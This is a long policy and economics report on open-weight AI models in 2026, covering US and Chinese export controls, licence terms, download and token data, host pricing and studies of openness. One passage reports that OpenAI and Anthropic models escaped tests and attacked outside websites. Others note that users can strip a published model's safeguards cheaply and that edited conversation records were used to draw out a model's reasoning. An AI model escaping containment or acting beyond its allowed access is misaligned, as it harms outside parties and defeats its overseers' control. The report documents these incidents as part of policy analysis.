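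The signers of the industry letter accept that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. *Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from February 2026, takes a middle position. It recommends using tests of each model's risks, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, to decide how openly to release it.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, which the House committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The same freedom can help defenders. Uren reports that after the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

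Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the field. A programmer who finds a security flaw can often write a fix in a day, though users may be slow to install it. Amodei fears that in biology, an attacker with a capable model could quickly make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish because of its knowledge of viruses, even if its hacking skills alone would not rule out publication.

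The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it when they run it themselves. Anthropic could count the exchanges it blames on Chinese developers because every request went through its own computers, but Moonshot gets no such record from people who run K3 on theirs. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House committee says that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

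Supporters of openness answer that closed models are not safe by default. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their models had escaped tests and attacked outside websites, and the letter's signers point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. These risks are real, but they don't make open models less dangerous.

### The arguments for openness

The strongest commercial argument is price. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, summarises the House committee's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, open-weight models, mostly Chinese, received 60% of the tokens Americans sent through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American businesses, but its figures also leave out companies that run the weights on their own machines.

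The committee replies that these prices may not last. It says Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and points to new licences that make large users negotiate. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's behaviour in the summer partly supports this. But a Chinese developer that raises its API price cannot raise the cost of running weights that people already have, so published weights also limit how much it can exploit its customers.

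Companies also value control over the model and their data. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, told the committee that closed models offered "limited flexibility". The committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this warning vague, since any AI system could have hidden flaws, and notes that the companies in the committee's report already take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, treats all output from its models as untrusted.

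Researchers need a model's weights to study how changes to it affect its behaviour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research. The letter's signers argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because many people can find faults and develop safeguards. Amodei disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Outsiders can find more faults when they have the weights, but they cannot repair the copies other people are using.

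Open weights also protect customers from losing a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, because they can keep running the copy they downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

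### Who would gain from limits

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say stricter scrutiny of open models could lead to "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Uren repeats a claim by a source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic does this and argues that a ban would protect American AI companies without making anyone safer.

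The measures Anthropic does support would still help its business. Chip controls and defences against distillation slow the Chinese companies that offer the cheapest alternatives to Claude. Even a test with the same rules for everyone would be harder on open developers. Suppose an open and a closed model both give useful help with a biological weapon once their safeguards are off. The closed developer can add filters, monitor its customers and go on selling, while the open developer has to retrain the model or keep the weights private.

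That difference reflects a real difference in risk, so the test is not unfair just because Anthropic benefits from it. But because Anthropic benefits, details such as who runs the test and how dangerous a model must be to fail are important. An independent tester with published thresholds would answer much of the critics' concern.

The letter's signers have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Dell sell computing, and Meta began publishing Muse weights again within weeks of signing. Thousands of companies running open models would be a better market for Nvidia than a few closed developers that design their own chips.

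### What a law could reach

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The main places where a government could step in differ greatly in what they control:

| Point of control | Example from the dispute | What escapes |
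|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres | Models already trained; Chinese chips |
| A closed model on its developer's computers | The June order to Anthropic | Very little |
| The developer, before release | The mandatory tests that Amodei wants | Developers in other countries |
| Hosts | A 2025 proposal to make American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches | Hosts abroad; companies that run the model themselves |
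| Government purchases | Proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Most private use |
| A downloaded file | A ban on possession or use | Nearly everyone who ignores it |

The June order took effect immediately because only Anthropic held the weights. Its legal basis is less certain. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not count as an export under the Commerce Department's rules, which have treated cloud computing as a service rather than the release of a technology.

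Publication is even harder to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. Washington could in principle require American developers to get permission before they publish, but the developers would probably challenge the rule as a limit on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, an American appeals court held that the constitution protects source code. Weights communicate much less to a human reader, so a court might protect them less.

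Hosts are easier to control, especially those that have signed contracts with a Chinese developer, as Amazon has with Moonshot. The government could also order Hugging Face to delete a model, but copies elsewhere would remain.

The Entity List is weaker than the public threats suggested. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models without a licence, but American companies still download models from Z.ai, which has been on the list since January 2025. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai's products are also available on Amazon's cloud.

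A ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. If Composer 2 counts because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to replace its main product. If it does not count, any company could avoid the ban by training a Chinese model further and renaming it. The House committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a model without revealing its origin.

### What Washington did by December

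Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower American response of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for domestic models. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits can draw out the model's reasoning.

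Congress moved in the same direction in early September, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 20 November the House homeland-security and China committees published their report. Its main proposals would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Safak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The committees also want an American alternative at a competitive price, which Uren considers their best idea because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models.

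The House committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which cost the United States 5 billion dollars to replace. The comparison fits in that cheap products spread before officials react. But a company can replace a model by changing software, which may take months, without removing hardware from towers.

The strongest rules concern chips. From 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing at a foreign data centre, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also formally repealed Biden's controls on weights, which no one had ever enforced. Moonshot rents much of its computing overseas and expects the time between its major models to double if it loses that access entirely.

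On 3 December three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment cleared their last committee obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They would limit China's ability to train new models but not restrict the use of weights that Chinese companies have already published. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party's AI policy will look like.

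### Beijing's draft export controls

In July President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi next spoke of the need for security and control. Chinese regulations routinely give equal weight to development and security.

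Webster sees several reasons why Beijing has allowed open releases so far. They spread Chinese technology, attract investors and staff to Chinese start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' high prices. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to make officials restrict open releases.

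On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least $10^{26}$ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

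Weights that are already public are exempt, so the rule would not affect Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its successor would almost certainly need a licence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, and no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the limit on training. A successor to V4-Pro could still fall under the rule because of its popularity. ChinaTalk notes that the top-ten condition names no ranking body, which gives officials wide discretion. The draft would also ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure.

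The ministry promises simplified procedures, such as "automatic licensing", for open-source exports. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether this will mean a little extra paperwork or real control over what companies publish. The early evidence points to paperwork, since MiniMax published new weights only a week after registration became compulsory. But lawyers at the firm Akin wrote on 20 November, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that the scope of the rules was still unsettled.

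The draft is probably one reason Alibaba and Tencent weakened the hacking skills of their recent models. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's conditions for publishing followed in December.

### Countries that build on other people's weights

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded to the draft in October with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* The paper treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for openness, which would affect "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers.

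Such a shift would affect many governments. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which its author compiled with two CNAS researchers. Fifty of the projects are language models, and the developers of 40 of those have disclosed how they built them. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 started from existing open weights and 4 did both. So more than half of the 40 rely on weights that somebody else published, though presumably not all of those weights are Chinese.

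CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopted Chinese open weights uncritically, it would only exchange one dependency for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a deliberate Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them.

A ministry with a model built on Qwen depends less on Beijing than it would if the model were closed. Customers of Fable 5 lost their service within days of the June order. If Beijing stopped new releases, the ministry would be in much the same position as Thomson Reuters. It could keep its model but would need another base for the next version, such as Mistral's Large 4 or Muse Spark Open.

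Limits could also affect hosted services. The Straits Times reports that China would count deploying a covered model abroad as an export. If K3's successor met one of the conditions, Moonshot would need a licence to offer it through Amazon, even under a private contract that kept the weights secret. A government can prepare for such changes by saving a copy of each model's weights and licence while they are public.

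## Prices, hosts and downloads across the cases

Individual cases can't show how much a licence matters, because the models also differ in other ways, as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro do in size, price and quality. Data on hundreds of models can show which licence terms are common, how many companies sell each model and at what prices, but they are weaker evidence on whether the terms cause the differences in sellers and prices.

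### Which licences developers use

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face, as of 11 January 2026. Most had permissive licences:

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (223 Apache 2.0, 63 MIT, 21 others) | 307 | 61.4% |
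| Custom licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other stated terms, such as modified MIT | 12 | 2.4% |
| No stated licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Nearly a third of the permissive models were Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the licences nor the models' pages mention it. They also argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow such a policy.

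In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe a trend towards restriction. They weighted each model by its downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They paid people to annotate details such as licences for 2,875 models that made up about half of all downloads.

Their figures support only part of that description. They write that licences allowing open use are in steep decline, but these licences covered 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, about a tenth less than the average before 2025. The share under custom acceptable-use terms also fell, from 14.5% to 9.7%. The clearest growth was in models with no documented licence, from 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025. Attribution licences rose from 0.2% to 3.0%. Models that people can download only after accepting conditions or giving their details rose from zero to 3.6%.

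The two studies are compatible because most models can have permissive licences even as that majority shrinks. Chae and colleagues also count each model once, however often it is downloaded, while Longpre and colleagues count every download. A missing licence is also a restriction in a sense, because a careful company may avoid a model it has no permission to use.

Repeating either study would show little of what happened in the summer of 2026, because Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta wrote their hosting clauses for very large models, which few people download. If the developers of ten models in the sample of 500 replaced MIT with a revenue threshold, the permissive share would fall only from 61.4% to 59.4%. Restrictive terms are much more common among prominent models, and half of the downloadable models in Stephen O'Grady's survey had them.

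### Downloads by country and developer

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small models that only sort or search text, which can dominate download counts. It counts every request for a model's files on Hugging Face, removes unusual spikes from the older data, and assigns each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters.

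By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion (56%), American ones for 723 million (35%) and European ones for 163 million (8%). Chinese models had overtaken American ones the previous summer. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for most of the Chinese total, and in February it received more than twice as many downloads as the next eight large developers combined. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, people have adopted the models of newer Chinese developers such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot much less.

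Later figures show a bigger lead for Alibaba, but they come from different sources. According to Fortune (2026), the 3 billion downloads that Alibaba claimed in August covered only six months. Hugging Face put Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million for 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Either downloads grew very quickly or Alibaba counts more models and more websites.

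Counts of derived models have the same problem. Hugging Face lists 151,448 for Qwen, about half of Alibaba's own count, according to its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. The Hugging Face count is still 2.6 times Meta's total, and Google has 82,506.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

A download means that a computer requested a file. Software projects run automated tests, and each test may download a small model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose tests keep downloading an old 125-million-parameter Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A host may download a huge model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Models below 10 billion parameters therefore make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

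The counting rules also change the results. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and, for their rankings, only downloads in a model's first year. They include image models and treat independent users, who have no company or institution, as a separate group. By their count, China had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, the United States 15.8%, and independent users 33.8%.

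OpenRouter's records measure use more directly than downloads do, because they count the tokens each model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace. The table compares its token totals for the year to November 2025 with Lambert and Brand's download counts.

| Developer | Downloads by early 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter |
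|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | 5.6 trillion |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 million | 4.0 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 128 million | 14.4 trillion |
| Mistral | 124 million | 2.9 trillion |

DeepSeek had about a seventh of Qwen's downloads but two and a half times its token usage. People download small Qwen models to run themselves, while DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that most users pay a host to run them. Token usage also changes faster than downloads. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models by August 2025 but was still second in total downloads in 2026.

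OpenRouter's data are also biased, because its customers are mostly app developers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market. Longpre and colleagues therefore prefer filtered downloads, but Lambert and Brand find that the two measures show similar trends.

### The price gap between open and closed models

Open models are much cheaper than closed models of similar ability. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) regressed the logarithm of price for 152 models on their Artificial Analysis index score, whether they were open, and other features. The coefficient on being open was about −2, so an open model costs about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of what a comparable closed one does. Across their specifications, the discount is between 85% and 91%. In the 2026 journal version,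 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put it at about 90%.

Nagle and Yue used OpenRouter data too, but weighted prices by use. They found that open models cost 84% less than closed ones and caught up with the best of them within three to six months.

Still, in Nagle and Yue's data, closed models processed 80% of tokens on average and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue identified closed models that cost more than an open model and did worse on benchmarks, then calculated what customers would have paid if they had used the open model instead. Average prices would have fallen by over 70%. In a market of about $35 billion, that would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

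Nagle and Yue had data only on prices and benchmark scores. They say that customers may have other reasons for their choices, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models, so the figure should not be read simply as wasted money. A bank that may not use a Chinese model, for example, could not have made the saving. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open technology, though the paper states its assumptions plainly.

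Customers may also have needed time. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's closed model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025. The two estimates may differ because the studies treat free requests differently. By August 2026, open models' share of Americans' tokens had reached 60%.

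The price gap may have narrowed since 2025, at least among the most capable models. Moonshot charges more for K3 than OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in November 2025, when GPT-5 cost 1.25 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. However, K3 is also more capable than GPT-5.

### How many hosts, and do customers chase the lowest price?

According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most newcomers sold open models. But the companies concentrated on a few of these models. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 137 open models had one seller and 32 had two, while only 14 had at least ten. Published weights allow many hosts to compete, but most open models, including xAI's Grok 2, attract too few customers to support many hosts.

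Hosts of the same open model also charge very different prices. Demirer and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the prices divided by their average. If three hosts charge 1, 2 and 3 dollars, it is about 0.4. For some open models it reached 1.7. For closed models it was nearly zero. Demirer and colleagues think this is because developers' contracts fix the price, not because hosts compete. A narrow spread is therefore evidence of a commodity market only when sellers can set their own prices.

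Faster hosts tended to charge more, which explains part of the spread in prices. About 14% of offers for open models were more than five times as fast as the slowest offer for the same model.

A sharper test of a commodity is what happens when one host cuts its price. If customers did not care who ran the model, nearly all of them would move to the cheapest seller. Demirer and colleagues estimated the response with this equation, here simplified:

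$$\log Q_{imt}=\beta\log P_{imt}+\text{speed and other features}+\gamma_{mt}+\delta_{im}+\varepsilon_{imt}$$

- $Q_{imt}$ is the number of tokens that host $i$ sells of model $m$ on day $t$, and $P_{imt}$ is its price.
- $\gamma_{mt}$ removes everything that affects all hosts of a model on the same day, such as a burst of publicity.
- $\delta_{im}$ removes lasting differences between hosts, such as a good reputation.
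- $\varepsilon_{imt}$ is what remains unexplained.
- $\beta$ is the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%.

The estimated price elasticity of demand is about −1.1, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and its revenue hardly changes. In a commodity market, the same cut would increase sales much more.

The estimate probably understates how much price matters over a longer time. A firm facing an elasticity of −1.11 would earn the most by charging about ten times its cost (1.11 / (1.11 − 1)), but hosts of K3 that rent their chips charge far less than that. The statistical uncertainty is also large, and an elasticity of −1.5, which is consistent with the data, would mean a price of about three times cost. More importantly, the equation captures customers who react within days, so it would miss a company that needs two months to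 test a new host.

Customers are also slow to move between models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use responded only weakly to price. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* summarises related work as finding that a new model rarely takes its users from another developer. For example, most of the demand for a new Claude model from Anthropic doesn't come from users of Google's Gemini.

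Yet the most popular models change quickly. None of the top ten models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. Companies may keep their existing work with the same developer and send new kinds of work to whichever model is best at the time, which would explain both findings.

### Similar models under different terms

To isolate the effect of a licence, a researcher would need two equally good models that differ only in their terms. None of the studies has such a pair, but Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric allows a rough comparison. It divides a model's downloads some days after release by the downloads that the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. A score of 1 therefore means that the model is level with the tenth. These are the scores of five Chinese models with more than 250 billion parameters, 90 days after release:

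| Model | Licence | Score at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT; very large products must display the name | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | MIT | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Apache 2.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MIT | Below 1 |
| GLM-4.7 | MIT | Below 1 |

Moonshot's model, which has an extra licence condition, did best, and two models with the plain MIT licence did worst. The extra condition is a display rule that affects few users, so it was unlikely to deter many. But the table shows that a permissive licence is not enough to make a model popular. The models also differ in quality, timing and publicity.

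DeepSeek V3 is a closer comparison, because the first version was released under DeepSeek's own licence and the March 2025 update under MIT. By May 2026 the first version had 16.5 million downloads and the update had 5.2 million. The first version had been out three months longer, and many programs and guides probably still point to it. Even so, the MIT licence did not bring most downloaders to the update.

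Among small models, Llama 3.1 8B had 152 million downloads by the same date and Qwen2.5 7B had 134 million, though Llama's licence had more conditions than Qwen's Apache 2.0. The gap between the two families is much larger among derived models. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

A licence effect would produce that pattern, because people who only run Llama can mostly ignore Meta's terms, while those who publish an altered version have to follow the naming rule. But Alibaba also released far more models in more sizes, and Llama 4 was a disappointment, so developers had other reasons to build on Qwen.

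Prices do not follow licences neatly either. The table shows what four developers charged for their own large models in August 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Who needs the developer's consent to host it | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Nobody | $1.98 to $3.96 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Groups with over $10 billion in revenue | $4.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | About 2.4 trillion | Groups with over $50 million | $6 |
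| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Groups with over $20 million | $15 |

Model size may explain why prices appear to rise with stricter terms, since the two models with the strictest terms are also the largest, and larger models cost more to run. Alibaba and Moonshot have similar hosting clauses and models of similar size, but Moonshot's K3 costs two and a half times as much as Alibaba's model. Either Moonshot's shortage of chips or the high demand for K3 could explain that difference without the licence.

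Price per token can also be misleading, because some models generate many more tokens than others to finish the same task. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has a stricter licence than V4-Pro, cost less than half as much per task.

K3 and Muse Spark Open each had several hosts on the first day, so the developers are not the only sellers under the new clauses, although most of those hosts probably needed an agreement.

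### What bond markets did around releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for the economic effect of openness in the market for American government bonds. The yield on a long-term bond is the interest investors demand for lending over ten or more years. It tends to rise when investors expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. It could also rise if investors thought a catastrophe might make saving pointless.

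An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi had found that long-term yields fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, which gave 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025. For each release, the analysis covers the 15 trading days before it and the 15 after. Because many of these periods overlap, Björkegren estimated the average movement on each day of the period together:

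$$\Delta y_t=\sum_{i}\sum_{s=-15}^{15}\alpha_s\,\mathbb{1}[t=t_i+s]+\mu+\varepsilon_t$$

$\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, $t_i$ is the date of release $i$, and $\mu$ is the trend. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if day $t$ falls $s$ days after release $i$, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the $\alpha_s$ is the average movement in the yield around a release, beyond the trend.

In the simpler analysis, which uses medians, yields fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around open ones. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect. The equation gave the same pattern with slightly larger changes, and corporate bonds also followed this pattern. Björkegren found no clear difference between Chinese and other open models, or between stronger and weaker ones.

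Investors might expect open models to spread the gains from AI to more companies, which would then borrow to invest in computers and staff. They might also expect technology that anyone can use to bring faster growth or a greater chance of disaster. Björkegren mentions all these possibilities, but the bond data cannot distinguish between them.

The results could also have nothing to do with AI. They depend on the assumption that developers do not tend to release open models when yields are rising for other reasons. Each period lasts about six weeks, roughly the time between Federal Reserve meetings, so most periods include a decision on American interest rates. With only 47 releases, a few coincidences could affect the results. Björkegren finds the fall in yields around closed releases and the difference between the two groups more reliable than the rise around open releases, which in some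 tests is hard to distinguish from the trend.

The study also doesn't test licence terms. It treats every model with downloadable weights as open, so Llama with its 700-million-user limit counts the same as a model under Apache 2.0.

### Openness and licence fees

Habibi's model, which helped to explain xAI's delays, deals with when a developer should open an AI model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines how open a model should be and how much its developer should charge. The paper describes three companies over two periods. In the first, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to publish, and a customer then adapts the model for its own product. In the second, a rival developer arrives, and the customer either stays or switches.

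In the first period, openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more fees. In the second period, openness helps the rival, because the customer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with the rival's model. But the more the customer has used the first model, the better it knows that model's strengths and faults, which makes staying cheaper.

A hypothetical example, which leaves out the second-period fees, shows how these effects combine. Adapting either model from scratch costs the customer 10 million dollars. The customer saves 5 million on adapting the rival's model if the first developer publishes everything, and 2.5 million if the first developer publishes half. The customer chooses the cheaper model.

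| What experience saves the customer | Cost of staying | Most the developer can publish without losing the customer | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $9.5 million | 10% | Publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer go |
| $3 million | $7 million | 60% | Publishes 60% and charges a high fee |
| $4 million, because a low fee led to more use | $6 million | 80% | Publishes 80% and charges a low fee at first |

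Xu and colleagues' main result is that, under certain conditions, the best level of openness first falls and then rises as customers learn more from using a model. It goes from 100% to 60% and then back up to 80%. When customers learn little, keeping them would cost too much, so the developer earns what it can while it has them. When they learn a lot, attracting them with a low fee is the better choice, because their experience will keep them even if the developer publishes more.

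Suppose a government forced the developer in the last row to publish everything. The rival would then cost 5 million to adapt, less than the 6 million for staying, so the customer would leave. The developer would therefore have no reason to charge a low fee in the first period and would raise it. The customer might then adapt and use the model less than before, even though it was more open. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the loss in the first period is greater than the gain in the second. The trap can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to another model.

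Kimi K3 comes closest to the first row. Anyone can download and adapt it, but Moonshot charges large hosts a share of their revenue. The charge would make sense if Moonshot expected customers to switch to other models quickly, and the turnover among leading models on OpenRouter suggests that many do. But Moonshot's shortage of chips explains the charge at least as well.

Xu and colleagues' model fits DeepSeek badly, and the developer in it is more like Anthropic or Moonshot. They assume that a developer can publish everything and still collect a fee when someone else hosts its model, but a developer that uses the MIT licence cannot charge one. They also leave out independent hosts, whose competition probably explains much of the price gap that Demirer and colleagues found.

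Evidence on how much customers learn is mixed. Companies that send over 90% of their tokens to one model may do so because they know it well, as Xu and colleagues suppose, or because they have never tried to switch. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from the rapid rise of new open models that switching is easy. OpenRouter's records cannot settle this because they show which models customers use but not what they spend on adapting them.

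Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, offer some evidence that developers publish weights with long-term benefits in mind. They fitted their own model to Hugging Face data and found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If developers weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes, they must expect long-term benefits to cover the rest. The method cannot show that developers are right to expect those benefits, because it infers them from developers' decisions to publish.
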